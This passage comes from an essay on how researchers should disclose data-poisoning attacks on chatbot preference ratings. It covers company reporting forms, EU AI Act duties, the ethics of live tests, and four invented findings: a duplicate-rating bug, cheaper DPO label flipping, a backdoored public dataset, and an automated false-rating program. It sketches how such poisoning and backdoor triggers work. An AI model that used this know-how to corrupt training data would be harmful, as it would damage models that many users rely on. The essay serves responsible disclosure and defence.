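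Anthropic and Google also have forms for reporting vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to a comparison by Longpre and colleagues. Anthropic's form has five required questions and allows anonymous reports, while Google's has eight or nine and doesn't allow them. Google accepts reports of three of its four categories of prompt attack through its programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere. The term "vulnerability" is so broad that it's unclear whether either company would accept a report about dishonest ratings, so a researcher would need to ask.

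Researchers should send companies reports that fall outside a bounty, because a company can still read a report it won't pay for. But Longpre and colleagues found that many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing ways to report flaws, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Each company could remove much of the doubt by stating whether it accepts reports about poisoned ratings and what evidence it would want.

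### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attack, where appropriate with measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a general chatbot doesn't automatically qualify. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and the earliest now apply from December 2027.

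The models behind leading chatbots are more likely to fall under Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to regulators. The article doesn't mention data poisoning.

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the Act as an early example of compulsory incident reporting. The article requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. A serious incident means harm such as a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. An attack that researchers have tried only on their own small models has caused no such harm, and even a false claim planted in a popular chatbot might not qualify. Developers therefore can't rely on these reports to learn about new attacks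 on preference data.

Other laws require organisations to have a way of receiving reports. Cattell and colleagues list several, including rules for US civilian agencies and EU rules for software makers and operators of critical infrastructure. Such rules don't require researchers to report what they find, and they may not require organisations to treat a dishonest rating as a vulnerability.

An outside academic who discovers an attack has none of these duties, but still has to obey laws against computer misuse and may be bound by a company's terms of use. ICML holds authors responsible for complying with the AI Act where it applies, but the banned practices it lists, such as AI systems that harmfully manipulate people, don't include publishing an attack. If a researcher works for a developer, however, their learning of a serious incident could trigger the employer's duty to report it.

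Unlike ICML, ACL Rolling Review asks ethics reviewers in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* not to rely on national or regional laws, since the authors may live elsewhere. The same attack paper could therefore get a legal question from a reviewer at ICML but not at an ACL conference.

### Testing on a live product

A test of false ratings on a live chatbot succeeds only if the company trains on the ratings and the new model gives worse answers, including to people who never agreed to take part. In much other security research, testers can avoid affecting anyone else by breaking into only their own account or their own copy of a program.

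In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX asked researchers to weigh the harm that a live test could do to other users and to the service, including the risk of corrupting its state. It also asked them to consider other methods, even more difficult ones, and to make the experiment smaller if possible. A smaller experiment doesn't help much when the attack uses ratings, because the researcher learns little about whether the attack works unless there are enough ratings to change a model that millions of people may use.

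The researcher also can't stop the experiment after submitting the ratings. The company may train on them months later, and the researcher may have no way to withdraw them. Even a company that wanted to help might not be able to find them if, like Anthropic, it separates ratings from users' identities. OpenAI's opt-out from training isn't a safeguard either, because it doesn't cover rated conversations.

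A researcher could choose a harmless falsehood, such as a claim about an invented animal that hardly anyone would ask about. This reduces the likely harm, but the ratings still change weights that the model uses for other answers. A harmless test could also badly underestimate the danger, because Hilel and colleagues' attack worked far better with insecure code than with an invented animal.

Researchers have faced consequences for testing on people without asking. In 2020, a team at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether they would notice. In 2021, a senior maintainer barred the university from contributing, and the team withdrew its paper. The researchers said they had pointed out the flaws before anyone adopted the changes. Someone who tests an attack by submitting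 false ratings can't step in before the harm starts, because that is also when the first evidence that the attack works appears.

USENIX explicitly calls it unethical for researchers to foresee a bad outcome and go ahead anyway, even if they then document how others might avoid it.

The company can avoid these problems by running the test on a private copy of its system. It could also give the researcher a test account and exclude that account's ratings from training. With a test account, the researcher would learn whether the company's filters detect the ratings, but not how the ratings affect a model.

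A company may refuse to authorise a test, which leaves the public without independent evidence. That is a real drawback, but an unauthorised test probably wouldn't supply good evidence either, because companies change many things between one version of a model and the next. A researcher who saw a new falsehood appear couldn't tell whether the ratings had caused it.

### Four findings

The four findings below are invented, and no conference, company or regulator has set rules for them specifically. The recommendations apply the rules and arguments already described and are not an established standard.

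| Finding | Whom to tell | What to delay | What to publish | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product's rating button accepts the same rating many times | The company, then a coordinator such as CERT if it doesn't reply | Everything, for up to 90 days | The fault, the evidence and the company's response | The exact steps, if they still work |
| DPO needs fewer flipped labels than people thought | Large developers and the makers of popular training software | Everything, for two or three weeks | The theory, the access needed and the results | Attack code, if outsiders could use it |
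| A public preference dataset contains poisoned records | The maintainer and the site that hosts the data | The list of records, for a few days | The affected versions and records | Annotators' identities |
| A program submits false ratings from many accounts | Every company whose product it might work on | Everything, for up to 90 days | The cost, the results and some of the signs that expose it | The program |

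### A faulty rating button

Suppose a chatbot's server accepts the same thumbs-up a hundred times. An embargo should work well here, because one company can repair the fault on its own. The researcher can demonstrate the fault by sending one honest rating twice, without submitting any false ratings. This shows only that the server accepts duplicates. The company may remove them before training, so the researcher shouldn't claim that they change the model.

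People who favour full disclosure could object that other companies may have the same fault and would hear nothing for 90 days. The researcher can mostly answer this objection by running the same small test on other chatbots and writing to any company whose product fails it.

People disagree more sharply if the deadline passes and the company has done nothing. Someone who favours withholding would describe the fault but leave out the steps for exploiting it. Others would reply that a company has less reason to hurry if it knows the steps will stay secret. Customers of ordinary software sometimes need the details to protect themselves, but a chatbot's users can't repair its rating system, so publishing the steps would help them only by embarrassing the company. A public description of the fault can do that too, so the case for leaving out the steps is stronger here than usual.

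### A result about DPO

Suppose a team shows that attackers can corrupt a model trained with DPO by flipping half as many labels as earlier work suggested. The NeurIPS rule offers no guidance here. For widespread weaknesses, USENIX suggests going through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. But nobody has a list of everyone who uses DPO, so most users can learn of the result only when the team publishes it.

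A short notice period still has some value because it gives developers with private data time to check their own systems before journalists call. A long embargo would mostly delay the warning to everyone else. Few attackers can reach a developer's preference data, so early publication would help them little.

The disagreement is mainly about whether to release the code. Supporters of full publication want others to test defences with it, while those who favour withholding it worry that it would spare an attacker months of work. The right choice depends on what the code needs to run. Pathmanathan and colleagues' method is of little use to someone without the developer's own data, so releasing code like that adds little danger. If the code produced a list of ratings that any user could submit to any chatbot, the team should treat it like the automated program and give the companies 90 days.

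### A poisoned public dataset

When a researcher discovers poisoned records in a public dataset, the attack has already happened. The victims don't know about it, though the attacker does, so every day of secrecy lets more people train on the bad data.

The researcher should first make sure that the records are poisoned. Votes that go against the majority may be honest, but poisoning is more likely if they all favour one product or if the questions contain the same strange phrase. Even then, the cause could be a programming error, so the announcement should identify the records without accusing an annotator.

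A backdoor makes disclosure harder to time. Developers need the trigger phrase to test models they have already trained, but anyone else who learns it can use it against those models. Giving the phrase only to developers wouldn't protect those models for long, because the phrase is in the public records and a list of bad records leads straight to it. Removing the records without publishing a list doesn't help much either, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of the dataset.

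A few days' notice lets the maintainer prepare a clean version and known users of the dataset test their models. The researcher should then publish the full list. Advocates of full disclosure would skip the notice, and they would be right to if the poison were plain label flipping, which has no trigger phrase for others to misuse.

The maintainer should release a new version and formally withdraw the old one. NeurIPS tells authors to stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. Keeping a restricted copy for such audits would let other researchers check the evidence.

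### A program that automates the attack

The last finding is a program that opens accounts, gets a chatbot to state a chosen falsehood and approves the answer. Users can do this by hand, but the program removes the main limit, their time. At GPT-5's rate of false answers and one minute per attempt, one person would need about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to collect 100,000 false answers. A program could run as fast as the company's limits on accounts allowed.

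This finding fits OpenAI's published programme best of the four, because the company asks for reports of ways around its controls on automated use. The researcher should test the program only on a private model and tell the company that they did so. The company can then run the program against a private copy of its own product.

People who favour full disclosure reasonably object that limited sharing is unfair, because the largest companies would receive the program while a small developer that had never heard of the researcher would have nothing to test its defences with. The researcher could share the program on request, but checking who is asking takes time, as Grover's makers found. Still, the study of 473 exploited software flaws supports caution about releasing attack code before companies have a defence.

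People still disagree about what should happen after 90 days. Many supporters of coordinated disclosure would release the program once the companies they told had built a defence. Supporters of withholding would keep it private permanently, and they have the better argument, because the program remains useful to attackers as long as any chatbot lacks a defence.

Developers who never receive the program still need to know what its activity looks like, but attackers will read the same description and change their methods. The researcher can publish the signs that are hard to hide, such as many new accounts approving the same unusual claim. The researcher should privately send the companies any signs that an attacker could remove by changing a line of code, such as a regular delay between ratings.
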